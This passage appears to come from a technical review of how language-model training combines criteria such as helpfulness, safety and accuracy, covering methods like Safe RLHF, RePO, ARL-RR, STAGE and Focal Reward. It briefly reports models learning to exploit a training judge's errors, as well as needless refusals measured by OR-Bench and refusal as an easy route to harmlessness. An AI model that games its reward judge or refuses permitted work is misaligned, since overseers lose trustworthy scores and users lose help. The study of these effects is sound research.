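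The reference rewards replace weights. A lower reference makes a criterion easier to satisfy, so training shifts sooner to the others. For helpfulness combined with harmlessness, the researchers set the references from the starting model's answers to each prompt. Poorly chosen references can undo the benefit. In a test with helpfulness alone, transforming the rewards with a fixed reference of zero did worse than leaving them unchanged. The assumption that judgments are independent can also fail, for example when a halo effect makes a rater approve or reject an answer on every criterion.

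### When the choice of rule made no difference

Williams compared seven rules for combining scores and found no differences between them that could be distinguished from noise. The rules were a weighted sum, the minimum, the soft minimum, the median, a low quantile, the geometric mean, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the scores. To produce the scores, he used GPT-3.5-Turbo to compare answers on 12 criteria, including factuality, toxicity and empathy, and trained a separate preference model for each criterion. Policies trained with any of the rules beat one trained on a single preference model.

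That comparison used GPT-2-medium, a model from 2019, and GPT-4-Turbo picked the better of two answers. Most pairs of answers from such a weak model probably differ in overall quality, and when one answer is better on every criterion, these rules usually pick the same winner. They disagree mainly about answers with uneven strengths, like A and C, which can become common when a more capable model is trained for longer. The 10-point differences in appropriateness with Qwen3-4B show that the choice of rule can matter a great deal.

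The experiment supports using separate criteria, whichever rule combines them. Crowdworkers also preferred a Llama-2-7B model trained with separate criteria to one trained on a single preference model. Another advantage of the weighted sum is that its fitted weights showed people in the training data preferred more sycophantic answers. A developer could set the weight on sycophancy to zero, though the sum would then match the data slightly less well.

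### What a holistic score gives up

Gunjal and colleagues distinguish explicit aggregation, which adds up separate verdicts, from implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the rubric and gives one score. Implicit aggregation still depends heavily on the rubric. In one of their experiments, a model trained on a judge's overall ratings scored 23.9 percent on HealthBench when the judge had no rubric, and 35.9 percent when the judge had a rubric written with access to a reference answer. Showing the judge a reference answer but no rubric gave 31.7 percent, so the criteria helped beyond the information in the reference.

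Removing the importance labels from the rubrics did not lower the model's score, which was 38.8 percent without them and 37.2 percent with them. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9 percent. This suggests developers can get much of the benefit of a rubric without tuning its weights.

A holistic score gives the developer less control over how the judge weighs the criteria. C may still score high if the judge gives its thoroughness more weight than its dangerous instructions. The developer would see only the high score and have no safety weight to raise. Rewriting the judge's instructions might help, but it could also change how the judge treats every other criterion, as could replacing the judge with a newer model.

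Errors are also harder to find, because a developer can no longer check the judge's verdict on each item. Yu and colleagues use ordinary code to check criteria that have exact answers, such as a time or a position in an image, which works only if those criteria have their own scores. A developer cannot detect a halo effect from a single number. The scale is also coarser. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt and scored them from 1 to 10, so if the judge uses whole numbers, some answers must tie even when they meet different criteria.

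A developer could give up less by using a separate safety score as a veto and leaving the other criteria to a holistic judge. Strength on one criterion could then offset failure on another only where this does limited harm, though none of these teams tested that combination.

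## Training on criteria separately

The combining rules discussed so far give the training algorithm one number per answer, but several recent methods use more than one signal. Some train on one criterion at a time or add criteria in stages, while others treat safety as a limit. These methods still have to weigh accuracy against safety, and most do so through a schedule, a threshold or an updating formula.

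### One group of criteria at a time

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at Amazon, describes a method called ARL-RR. The team sorted the rubric items in HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, into five groups: completeness, accuracy, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. In each pass through the training prompts, the reward covers only one group, and the next pass uses another. The team trained on 4,000 prompts, tested on another 1,000 and averaged the results of five runs.

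| Model | All items summed | One group at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.762 | 0.788 |

Each training step also took about half as long, because the judge had fewer items to read. Alternation had a similar advantage with Llama and Mistral models and with two other training algorithms. The paper describes its standard errors as under 0.2 points out of 100, but gives 1.67 for the 14B model. The larger figure may be a misprint, but if it isn't, the gain at that size could be due to chance.

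Qwen3-32B judged the answers in both training and testing, so a model could have scored higher partly by learning to fit that judge. Another experiment reduces this concern. Lan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with weaker judges and had Qwen3-32B score the results. A 4-billion-parameter training judge gave the summed version 0.85 and the alternating version 0.84, while Qwen3-32B gave them 0.63 and 0.66. The pattern was the same with two other weak judges. Both versions learned to exploit the training judge's errors, but the alternating version seems to have done so slightly less.

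A HealthBench score is a weighted sum of verdicts on rubric items, so alternation did better on the summed objective than training on the sum did. This suggests that a sum can be hard to optimize, but not that it is the wrong goal. The comparison uses only overall scores, so it doesn't show whether any group of criteria got worse.

### Does averaging weaken the signal?

Lan and colleagues explain the gains with a theorem about variance. Suppose the rewards for all the groups have variance σ², no two of them correlate above ρ, and β₁ to βₘ are the groups' shares of the total weight. Then:

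variance of combined reward < σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × (β₁² + … + βₘ²))

With five equally weighted groups and ρ = 0.25, the combined reward has less than 40 percent of the variance of a single group's reward. The researchers also found lower variance in practice. Among 16 answers to the same prompt, it averaged 0.10 for the combined reward and 0.16 to 0.20 for the separate groups. They argue that smaller differences between answers give the model less to learn from.

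The theorem requires equal variances. If one of two uncorrelated criteria has a variance of 1 and the other 0.04, their average has a variance of 0.26, well above that of the second criterion.

A more serious difficulty is that GRPO, the algorithm used in the main experiments, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so shrinking all the reward differences by the same factor doesn't change the advantages. Lower variance therefore weakens learning only if the judge's errors shrink less than the real differences between answers.

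Often the errors should shrink more. Suppose each of five groups has a score variance of 4, of which 3 comes from real differences and 1 from judging errors. Suppose also that the real differences correlate at 0.5 across groups and the errors at 0.16. Averaging the five scores gives:

- real differences: 3 × (0.5 + 0.5 / 5) = 1.80
- errors: 1 × (0.16 + 0.84 / 5) = 0.33

The total variance falls from 4 to 2.13, but the share that reflects real differences rises from 75 to 85 percent, so in this example the average measures overall quality more reliably. That share would fall if a halo effect made the errors correlate more strongly than the real differences. Lan and colleagues did not measure the judge's errors, so we can't tell from their variance figures which case applies. Each group also has fewer items than the whole rubric, and an average of fewer pass-or-fail verdicts tends to vary more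 for that reason alone.

Alternation can even lose information. Only 1,491 of HealthBench's 5,000 prompts have any accuracy items, and some have just one. If the sampled answers all pass that item or all fail it, the model learns nothing from the prompt while training on accuracy, even though other items might have distinguished between the answers.

The gains may have other causes. A judge with a shorter list of criteria may judge each one more carefully, as the evidence on the halo effect suggests. Changing the schedule also changes how much each group of criteria counts.

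### How a schedule sets weights

Let g₁ and g₂ be the directions of fastest improvement for accuracy and completeness, like those defined earlier for safety and reasoning. After n₁ small steps on accuracy and n₂ on completeness, the parameters have moved by approximately:

step size × (n₁g₁ + n₂g₂)

Training for n₁ steps on one criterion and n₂ steps on another would move the model's parameters in the same direction as training on a weighted sum with weights proportional to n₁ and n₂, so the time spent on a criterion acts as its weight. A rubric sum weights each group of criteria by its points, while alternation gives each group equal time and normalizes its scores separately, which resembles GDPO with equal weights. Lan and colleagues compared alternation with the rubric sum but not with an equally weighted sum of normalized scores, so the change in weights may explain some of the improvement.

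The approximation fails over longer periods because training on accuracy changes which step is best for completeness. Each pass in ARL-RR takes about 500 updates, so the order of the groups can affect the result.

The researchers tested the effect of group order with Qwen3-4B over 15 passes. Fixed orders chosen at random averaged 0.712. They then tried a search. Before each full pass, they trained a copy of the model on each group using a fraction of the data, then chose the group whose copy scored highest. With 30 percent of the data in each trial, the final score was 0.746. The search used each of the five groups exactly three times, so the improvement came from the order rather than from training more on some groups. This 3.4-point gain was larger than the 2.6-point gain from alternation in the main experiment.

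The search increased training time by about 30 percent, and for every full pass, its five parallel trials used as much computing as another one and a half passes. The paper mentions only one set of test prompts. If the search also used them to choose between copies, its scores are somewhat inflated. The search used an overall score to choose what to train next, so it brought scalarization back at a higher level.

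### Safety as a limit

A developer may want the most helpful model that stays within a limit on harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) presents a training method for this goal. Crowdworkers checked answers for 14 categories of harm, then ranked the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed on 69 percent of helpfulness rankings and 67 percent of harmlessness rankings, compared with 62 percent when workers gave one overall preference.

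The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost is meant to be positive for a harmful answer and negative for a harmless one. Ideally no answer would have a positive cost, but that is hard to guarantee, so the researchers limited the average cost instead. The model then learns to maximize:

average reward − λ × (average cost − limit)

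The number λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it as a learned price of breaking the limit. It changes during training according to:

new λ = λ × exp(α × λ × (average cost − limit))

Here α controls how fast λ changes. With λ = 1 and α = 0.04, an average cost 5 points above the limit raises λ to 1.22, while an average 5 points below lowers it to 0.82.

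At any moment this is a weighted sum. Safe RLHF divides the objective by 1 + λ, so helpfulness has a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and safety a weight of λ/(1 + λ). When λ rises from 1 to 1.22, safety's weight rises from 50 to 55 percent. The limit affects which answers the update favors only through λ, because subtracting the same constant from every answer's reward leaves the advantages unchanged. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) expresses the general case, with any number of limits, as a single aggregated reward with each limited criterion weighted by its multiplier.

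The medical answers illustrate how a limit sets the weight. Take the earlier goal of the highest average completeness with average safety of at least 0.6. For a given λ, the reward is completeness + λ × safety:

- A: 0.4 + 0.9λ
- B: 0.6 + 0.6λ
- C: 1.0 + 0.3λ

If λ is below 1, C has the highest reward, so training makes C more common, average safety falls below the limit, and λ rises. If λ is above 1, A has the highest reward, so training makes A more common, average safety rises above the limit, and λ falls. If λ is exactly 1, A and C tie, and the half-and-half mixture just meets the limit.

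The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model makes this switch gradual. It also makes the weight needed to meet the limit depend on the starting model. If the penalty has strength β and the starting model gives A and C equally often, λ must be 1. If it gives C four times as often as A, λ must be 1 + 2.31β. Setting a limit can be more convenient than setting a weight because λ adjusts until the average reaches the limit, so the developer doesn't need to calculate λ. Choosing the limit is still a value judgment, but it concerns an outcome the developer can measure.

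### Why the multiplier can oscillate

Without that penalty, the model in this example could keep switching between A and C. Its average over training might be close to the desired mixture, but developers normally deploy the final model, which might give almost only C.

Li and colleagues show that this can happen even in a very simple version of the problem, where one set of numbers is adjusted to raise a quantity and another to lower it. If each set has only one number, the step size is a, and the strength of the interaction is s, each round of updates multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + a²s²). This factor is always greater than 1, so the updates spiral outward. They propose predicting the next update for both the model and the multiplier and correcting for it. They prove that the final policy then reaches the solution if it can be any probability distribution over answers.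 For a neural network, they prove only that it gets close, with an error that depends on the network and the quality of the estimates.

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B, an early open model, adding new adversarial prompts in the later rounds. The share of answers that crowdworkers marked as harmful fell from 53.1 to 2.5 percent, and people also rated the final model as more helpful.

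The team also compared one round of the method with seven fixed values of λ, from 0.01 to 100. GPT-4 judged the results, and none of the fixed weights did as well on helpfulness and harmlessness together. This is evidence that adjusting the weight during training helps, although the values tested were far apart, with none between 2 and 5. Safe RLHF still uses a weighted sum, and if training always found the best policy for its weight, a fixed λ equal to the final one would do just as well.

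### When safe answers make up for unsafe ones

A limit on average cost lets very safe answers offset harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its example, one answer has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, but the second answer is still harmful.

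Their method, RePO, counts only positive costs:

reward − λ × max(cost, 0)

In RePO, a safe answer gets no extra reward for being even safer, so it can't offset a harmful one. The penalty multiplier, λ, rises as long as any sampled answer is unsafe, up to a cap, and never falls. RePO still gives each answer a single number, so a helpful but unsafe answer can have a high reward when λ is small, as with any penalty that isn't absolute.

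| Model | Safe answers, cost model | Safe answers, GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before training | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| with Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| with RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B before training | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| with Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| with RePO | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The cost model that scored these answers also supplied the training signal, so GPT-4's judgments, mostly on other prompts, are a better test. The Llama comparison is also cleaner, because Peng and colleagues trained that model with both RePO and Safe RLHF, whereas an Alpaca model trained with Safe RLHF was already publicly available. RePO had a large advantage in both comparisons. Even so, GPT-4 judged more than a quarter of RePO's answers unsafe, although its rule aims to make every answer safe.

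*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is above the limit, so safety's weight is either zero or λ. The paper proves that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least the largest possible reward divided by ε. With rewards of up to 10 and a tolerance of 0.01, λ would have to be at least 1,000, but the team used a moderate value in practice. Because the limit applies to the average cost, safe answers can still offset harmful ones.

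Pandit and colleagues also criticize how Safe RLHF measures harm. When raters compare two harmless answers, its cost model learns to give one of them a higher cost, which can push that cost above zero and class the answer as unsafe. In one case, this happened to an answer that told the user to call a locksmith or wait. Pandit and colleagues instead trained their cost model only on safe and unsafe labels. People preferred their model's answers in about 60 percent of comparisons, but the team had changed both the penalty and the cost model, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of either change. Dai and colleagues had found that using a safety classifier as the cost signal improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF's cost model did. The two classifiers were trained on different data, which may explain the disagreement.

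Training a model under these limits does not guarantee that it will stay within them once deployed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee of this and proposes a method that meets the limit with a stated probability.

### Adding criteria in stages

A developer with many criteria can introduce them gradually. In *STAGE*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 15 criteria, including accuracy, creativity and ethical compliance. They used a short trial run to rank the criteria from hardest to easiest, then started training with the hardest and added one at a time without dropping any. They added each new criterion once scores on all the current ones had stayed close to their best levels, or after 100 steps at the latest.

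Within each stage, STAGE gives the policy a single reward, the soft minimum described earlier with T = 1. This soft minimum favors weak criteria only mildly, since a criterion that scores 0 counts 2.7 times as much as one that scores 1. STAGE therefore uses scalarization throughout, and its stages determine when each criterion is added to the sum.

The team scored the trained models on 16 sets of test results that were separate from the 15 training criteria.

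| Training method | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 52.4 |
| One criterion after another | 6.6 | 23.1 |
| One after another, reverse order | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| All 15 combined from the start | 39.3 | 57.6 |
| STAGE | 44.8 | 62.9 |

Most of STAGE's advantage comes from two of the 16 results, both based on OR-Bench, a test of needless refusals. Without them, STAGE averages 40.3 on Qwen and 60.6 on Llama, compared with 40.7 and 59.4 when all criteria are combined from the start. A version of STAGE with the adaptive weights but without the rules for timing and order had most of the improvement on OR-Bench, so those rules aren't the main reason for it. This version averaged 38.1 on Qwen, slightly below the ordinary combined reward.

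Tong and colleagues trained each model once per method and relied on automatic judges. They suggest that future work test the adaptive weights with all 15 criteria from the start. That test would help separate the benefit of the weights from that of adding criteria gradually.

ARL-RR succeeded while training on one criterion after another led to collapse, but the two methods differed in several ways. ARL-RR used five broad groups of criteria and, in its longer runs, returned to each of them. The collapsed models were trained on narrow criteria without going back, and with a different algorithm, direct preference optimization. On several classification tests, Qwen's accuracy fell from about 50 percent to below 10 percent, which suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers. The collapse looks more like a breakdown in training than ordinary forgetting of earlier criteria, so it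 is weak evidence against alternation in general.

### Moving weight to unmet criteria

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, keep all the criteria in the reward from the start but change their weights as the model improves. For each prompt, they first rank the sampled answers using fixed weights. They then estimate how far each criterion is already met, giving more influence to the better answers. If this estimate is P, on a scale from 0 to 1, the new weight is proportional to:

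original weight × (1 − P)²

A tiny constant, omitted here, keeps the weight from reaching zero. Suppose clarity and following a required format start with equal weights, and the answers score 0.9 for clarity and 0.5 for format. The factors are 0.01 and 0.25, so format gets 96 percent of the weight. The method compares the answers in pairs using these weights, and each answer's reward depends on its wins and losses.

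The researchers tested the method on three models and six benchmarks that cover chat, writing, emotional understanding, science and health. The table gives the average over the benchmarks for the best rule of each kind.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto or lowest score | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.4 |
| Sum with fixed weights | 43.5 | 58.6 | 66.4 |
| Focal Reward | 45.7 | 60.0 | 68.9 |

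Focal Reward beat the best fixed sum in all 18 comparisons when it started from weights chosen by GPT-4o, and in 17 when it started from equal weights. On general prompts with the smallest model, the pass rate on initially hard criteria was 47.4 percent with Focal Reward and 39.2 percent with a fixed sum, while the two methods had almost the same pass rate on easy criteria. Focal Reward's answers were also about a fifth shorter, so the gains didn't come from adding text.

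Focal Reward's benefit depended on updating the criteria's weights during training. It averaged 48.6 across four benchmarks, but only 46.0 when the researchers kept the weights at their initial values. An equally weighted fixed sum averaged 46.1. The weight each criterion needs seems to change during training, which would explain why fixed weights did worse.

Focal Reward can also override a developer's priorities. If safety scores 0.95 and completeness scores 0.6, completeness gets 64 times as much weight as safety, relative to the original weights. If safety falls to 0.8, the ratio drops to 4, so the method does shift weight back to safety, but only after some answers have become less safe. The multiplier in Safe RLHF also falls when safety is good, but the developer sets a limit on acceptable harm, which Focal Reward lacks. Focal Reward could also keep putting weight on a criterion whose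 score stays low because the judge scores it inaccurately or because no good answer can meet it.

### The case for a plain sum

Researchers in multi-task learning, which trains one network on several tasks at once, have had a similar debate. Many designed special optimizers that compute a separate update for each task and then adjust the updates to reduce conflict between them. The method that removes the part of a safety update that hurts reasoning works this way. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared such optimizers with simply adding up the tasks' losses. With the usual techniques for stabilizing training and preventing overfitting, the plain sum matched or beat the special optimizers on popular tests in both supervised and reinforcement learning, and it needed less memory and time. Kurin and colleagues suggest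 that many of the special optimizers help partly because they act as regularization, which a developer can add to a plain sum directly.

Recent experiments with language models give this view some support. Tong and colleagues compared STAGE with six alternatives. Combining all 15 criteria from the start did better than the other five on both models, though it led the next best by less than a point. Huang and colleagues found that fixed sums beat the veto and lowest-score rules by about 3 to 5 points on average. These benchmarks mostly measure general quality, so the result is weaker evidence about the rare, serious failures that a veto is meant to prevent.

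The multi-task results are a good reason to check whether a new method's authors tuned the plain sum as carefully as their own method. They are less helpful for choosing between conflicting criteria. A large enough network can often learn two tasks well, and the weights then mainly affect how quickly it learns each one. But when an answer can't be both complete and safe, optimizing the sum better only makes the model follow the chosen weights more closely.

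## Leaving the tradeoff open until the model is used

The methods described so far fix the balance between criteria during training, so every user gets the same one. A developer can instead support many balances and let whoever uses the model choose. Whether this is worth the extra work depends on who knows the right weights and when they know them.

### Who knows the weights, and when

Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, distinguish three cases:

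- **Known weights.** The developer knows the combining rule before training and needs only one policy.
- **Unknown weights.** Nobody knows the weights during training, but someone will know them at the time of use. For example, a transport system has to balance travel time against pollution, and the price of pollution credits keeps changing. Planners can prepare a set of policies that includes the best one for any price, then choose by the current price.
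- **Decision support.** Nobody can state the weights. A new train line might spoil a beautiful view, and the members of a committee might disagree about how much that matters. They look at finished plans and pick one.

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) adds three variations. In the first, the system asks people about their preferences while it is still learning. In the second, the preferences change over time. In the third, a user picks a policy, reviews it and can switch to another before putting one into use.

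A general assistant mostly fits the unknown-weights case, because users differ in whether they want a short or a thorough answer, and each knows which when asking. But few people could put a number on how much brevity matters to them. Roijers and colleagues point out that weighing hypothetical tradeoffs can be much harder than choosing among real alternatives, so an assistant might do better to show two answers and let the user pick.

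A hospital tool is closer to decision support. Doctors, patients and administrators have different priorities, but they can test several finished versions on the hospital's own cases and choose one. They should look at individual answers as well as averages, since each patient gets only one answer. Hayes and colleagues note that patients would probably object to a random choice between medicines. Patients might also object to a version that randomly gives some of them the cautious answer A and others the dangerous answer C.

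A safety limit belongs to the known-weights case, because the developer knows the limit before training and leaves the user no weight to adjust. Roijers and colleagues treat it differently from an ordinary criterion by ranking any policy that breaks it below every policy that meets it.

### One model for each weighting

The most direct way to offer a choice is to train a separate model for each weighting. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, made this cheaper with MODPO, an extension of direct preference optimization. It needs pairs of answers that raters have compared on one criterion, such as helpfulness, and a reward model for each of the others. For helpfulness and safety with weights w₁ and w₂, it fits the trained model to this formula:

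chance that raters find the first answer more helpful = σ((g − w₂d) / w₁)

Here d is the first answer's safety reward minus the second's. The gap g measures how much more training has raised the first answer's probability than the second's:

g = β × (log(p₁ / q₁) − log(p₂ / q₂))

The trained model gives the two answers probabilities p₁ and p₂, the starting model gave them q₁ and q₂, and β is the penalty strength, as before.

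Suppose raters find C more helpful than A 73 percent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1 in helpfulness reward, and C's safety reward is 2 lower than A's. With a weight of 0.5 on each quality, the formula fits when g equals the weighted sum of the two gaps, 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. Training therefore makes C less likely relative to A, even though the raters found C more helpful.

In theory, MODPO has the same best policy as reinforcement learning on a weighted sum. In experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, which used two reward models in place of human raters, MODPO's tradeoffs between the two were at least as good as those of reinforcement learning. MODPO did better on helpfulness and reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because a model can easily learn that refusing is harmless. Each MODPO model took 4.0 GPU hours to train, compared with 13.8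 for reinforcement learning. For long answers to factual questions, training took 9.4 and 34.0 GPU hours, respectively.

Zhou and colleagues relied on automatic evaluators and plotted only results that were on a front. The plots therefore show the best tradeoffs the method found, but not how often a given weighting produced a worse model.

The main drawback is the number of models to train. If weights come in steps of 0.1 and add up to 1, there are 11 possible weightings of two criteria, 66 of three and 1,001 of five. At 4 GPU hours per model, training one for every weighting of five criteria would take about 4,000 GPU hours. A developer can train fewer models and offer a coarser choice, which may be enough for a hospital that wants to compare five or six versions.

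### Averaging the parameters of specialists

Rewarded soups, a method from 2023, needs only one model per criterion. The developer trains copies of one starting model, each on a single criterion, then averages their parameters:

θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λₖθₖ

Each θᵢ is the full list of one specialist's parameters, and the shares λ add up to 1. If a parameter is 0.2 in the accuracy specialist and 0.6 in the safety specialist, a soup with shares of 75 and 25 percent sets it to 0.3. The simplest approach uses the requested weights as the shares. The developer has to store every specialist, although each can be an adapter, a small set of additional parameters for a shared base model.

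Averaging models' parameters doesn't necessarily average their behavior, so the weights a user requests may not be the best shares to use in the average. In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) found that using the requested weights as shares lost up to 24.7 percent of the attainable weighted score on a summarization task. The best shares also depended on the prompt. Risky prompts needed a different mix from safe ones even when the user's priorities were the same.

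To deal with this, Kong and colleagues let small networks set the shares separately for each prompt and each layer of the model. An evolutionary search produces a collection of these networks with different tradeoffs, and the user's weights determine which one is used. On three tasks, the method covered a larger front and achieved higher weighted scores than the other adjustable methods they tested. It requires an extra search after the specialists are ready, but no retraining when a user's weights change.

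In *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025) compared soups with a summed reward when the weights were known and equal. They also tested their own method, which repeatedly merges the specialists during training and gives each merged model more specialist training.

| Task | Summed reward | Soups | Repeated merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 0.453 | 0.473 | 0.485 |
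| Small molecules | 1.291 | 1.306 | 1.402 |
| DNA sequences | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.593 |

Merging after every step amounts to training on the summed reward, and merging only at the end gives ordinary soups. The results suggest that an intermediate frequency works best, but the comparison on summaries gives the merging methods an advantage, because Ghari and colleagues tried seven sets of shares for them and kept the one with the highest average reward. Repeated merging also commits the developer to a weighting during training, so it suits cases where the weights are known in advance better than an assistant whose priorities can be adjusted.

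### One model that reads the weights

Directional Preference Alignment, the method of Wang and colleagues that puts weights in the prompt, trains and stores a single model. It aims to maximize this quantity, averaged over prompts and over many directions v:

v₁ × helpfulness + v₂ × verbosity

A direction is a list of weights whose squares add up to 1. Wang and colleagues sampled directions between pure helpfulness and an equal emphasis on helpfulness and brevity. They left out directions that reward length, because helpful answers already tended to be long. They used five directions per prompt and 16 answers per direction, and ran four rounds of training, each of which took about 60 GPU hours.

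An earlier method, SteerLM, puts target ratings in the prompt instead of weights. A user can then request a combination of ratings that no answer can achieve, such as a very helpful summary of *Romeo and Juliet* in hardly any words, and the model may respond unpredictably. Weights avoid this problem because some answer always has the highest weighted sum.

Wang and colleagues tested ten directions and found that their front dominated both SteerLM and a model trained with ordinary direct preference optimization, but they scored the answers with their own reward model. When GPT-4-turbo judged the answers, the new model was only competitive with the ordinary one, so part of its advantage probably came from fitting the reward model closely.

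More recently, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) compared the methods using similar amounts of computing for each, in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*. Their method, MO-ODPO, also puts weights in the prompt. It samples two answers, ranks them by the weighted sum and trains on the pair. They tested it on helpfulness against harmlessness, and on summary quality against factual accuracy.

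MO-ODPO's front dominated those of the other prompt-based methods and of soups made from specialists trained by reinforcement learning. Soups made from specialists trained on pairs scored highest on each criterion alone, but their compromises were worse. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to each specialist doing poorly on the criterion it never trained on. A single model trained on compromises avoids this problem. The experiments used PaLM 2 models, which date from 2023, and only two criteria at a time.

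### Mixing while the text is generated

The developer can also combine specialists by their outputs. Language models write one token at a time, and each specialist gives every possible next token a probability. Multi-objective decoding (MOD), a method from 2024, mixes these probabilities at each step. For specialists trained with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the mixture for two criteria is:

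log p = w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. For example, with two options and two equally weighted specialists, if one specialist gives an option a 90 percent chance and the other gives it 20 percent, the mixture gives it 60 percent.

If the weights add up to 1, this formula gives the policy that ideal training on the weighted reward would produce. The best specialist for a reward r gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r / β), so a weighted sum of the specialists' log probabilities contains the weighted sum of the rewards. The match is exact for the probabilities of whole answers but only approximate when mixing token by token, because the model chooses each token before the rest of the answer is written.

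*Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) keeps the language model frozen and chooses among possible next steps. A draft model proposes seven continuations, and three adapters score each one for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The system puts the three sets of scores on a common scale, combines them with the current weights and compares the continuations in pairs. Its ratings also account for how uncertain each score is. It scored 0.797 on a measure of balance based on the harmonic mean, which falls sharply if any criterion is weak. The best of five other methods that work during generation scored 0.750.

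Changing the weights takes only 0.05 milliseconds, but writing the answer takes more work than usual, since three adapters have to score seven continuations at every step. Gupta and colleagues summarize how costs differ between methods:

| Method | Models to train | Extra work at use |
|---|---|---|
| MODPO | One per weighting | None after choosing a model |
| Rewarded soups | One per criterion | Averaging parameters for each new weighting |
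| Weights in the prompt | One | None beyond a longer prompt |
| Mixing outputs | One per criterion | Running every specialist for each token |

Putting the weights in the prompt takes far fewer computing resources than the other methods when an assistant serves many people with different priorities. Soups suit a user who keeps the same weights for a long time, because one averaged model can then answer many prompts. Mixing outputs is useful when suitable specialist models already exist, but they must share a tokenizer.

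### Do models follow the requested weights?

*One Model for All* (2026) defines controllability as systematic variation in a model's behavior in response to users' stated preferences. Comparisons of fronts don't necessarily measure this. They usually use hypervolume, which *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) defines as the size of the region that a set of options dominates, measured from a low reference point. For the completeness and safety scores of answers A, B and C, the hypervolume measured from zero is 0.60 with B and 0.54 without it.

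Hypervolume doesn't depend on which users get which option. A model that gave C to users who asked for safety and A to users who asked for completeness would have the same hypervolume as one that did the opposite. So a developer also needs to check that raising a weight raises the corresponding score by a reasonable amount.

Gupta and colleagues plotted results for each weighting, and MO-ODPO's points were evenly spaced along its front. But they rounded weights to one decimal place during training and tested the same 11 weightings, so the plot doesn't show how the model handles new ones. Wang and colleagues tested ten directions spread over a continuous range, so their model had probably not seen most of those exact numbers, but it had seen similar ones. They did not test directions outside that range, such as a request for longer answers. The test is harder for soups, because each specialist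 trains on only one criterion and every compromise is new. Kong and colleagues found a loss of up to 24.7 percent with a simple soup.

Results also depend on which weightings a developer trains on. For summaries, Gupta and colleagues got the best results by drawing extreme weightings more often than balanced ones, but for helpfulness and harmlessness, an even spread worked best. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) studies this choice with a model that receives instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful."

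A request for 80 percent harmlessness and 20 percent helpfulness sets the weights on the two scores, not the percentage of answers that will be harmless. Harmlessness may not get 80 percent of the influence because, as in GRPO, influence also depends on how much each criterion's scores vary. Karmakar and colleagues prove this for choices made during generation. If helpfulness scores vary five times as much as harmlessness scores, harmlessness has only 44 percent of the influence. Rescaling the scores fixes this but, as in GDPO, can magnify trivial differences.

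Users can also ask for finer distinctions than the training signal supports. In *MOSLIM*, Zhang, Jiang and Yang (2025) let users request a level for each criterion, and trained a reward model to sort answers into those levels. The accuracy of their largest reward model fell from 96 percent with the coarsest levels to 38 percent with the finest. Some of the drop is unavoidable, since more levels mean more ways to be wrong and a near miss counts as an error. But a policy can't reliably learn distinctions that its reward model fails to make.

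Models with no special training are poor at following priorities written into the prompt. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave models a target level for some or all of the five HelpSteer2 attributes and asked them which of two answers fit the target better. Small models' accuracy fell to chance when the target covered all five attributes. The models also tended to choose highly rated answers even when the target was low.

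Accuracy rose from 57.2 to 68.4 percent when a 70-billion-parameter Llama model first scored both answers on each attribute and a formula then picked the one closer to the target. The method still picked the wrong answer almost a third of the time, even though choosing between two existing answers is easier than writing one to fit a target. Separate scoring also lets the system store the scores and apply a new target without running the model again.

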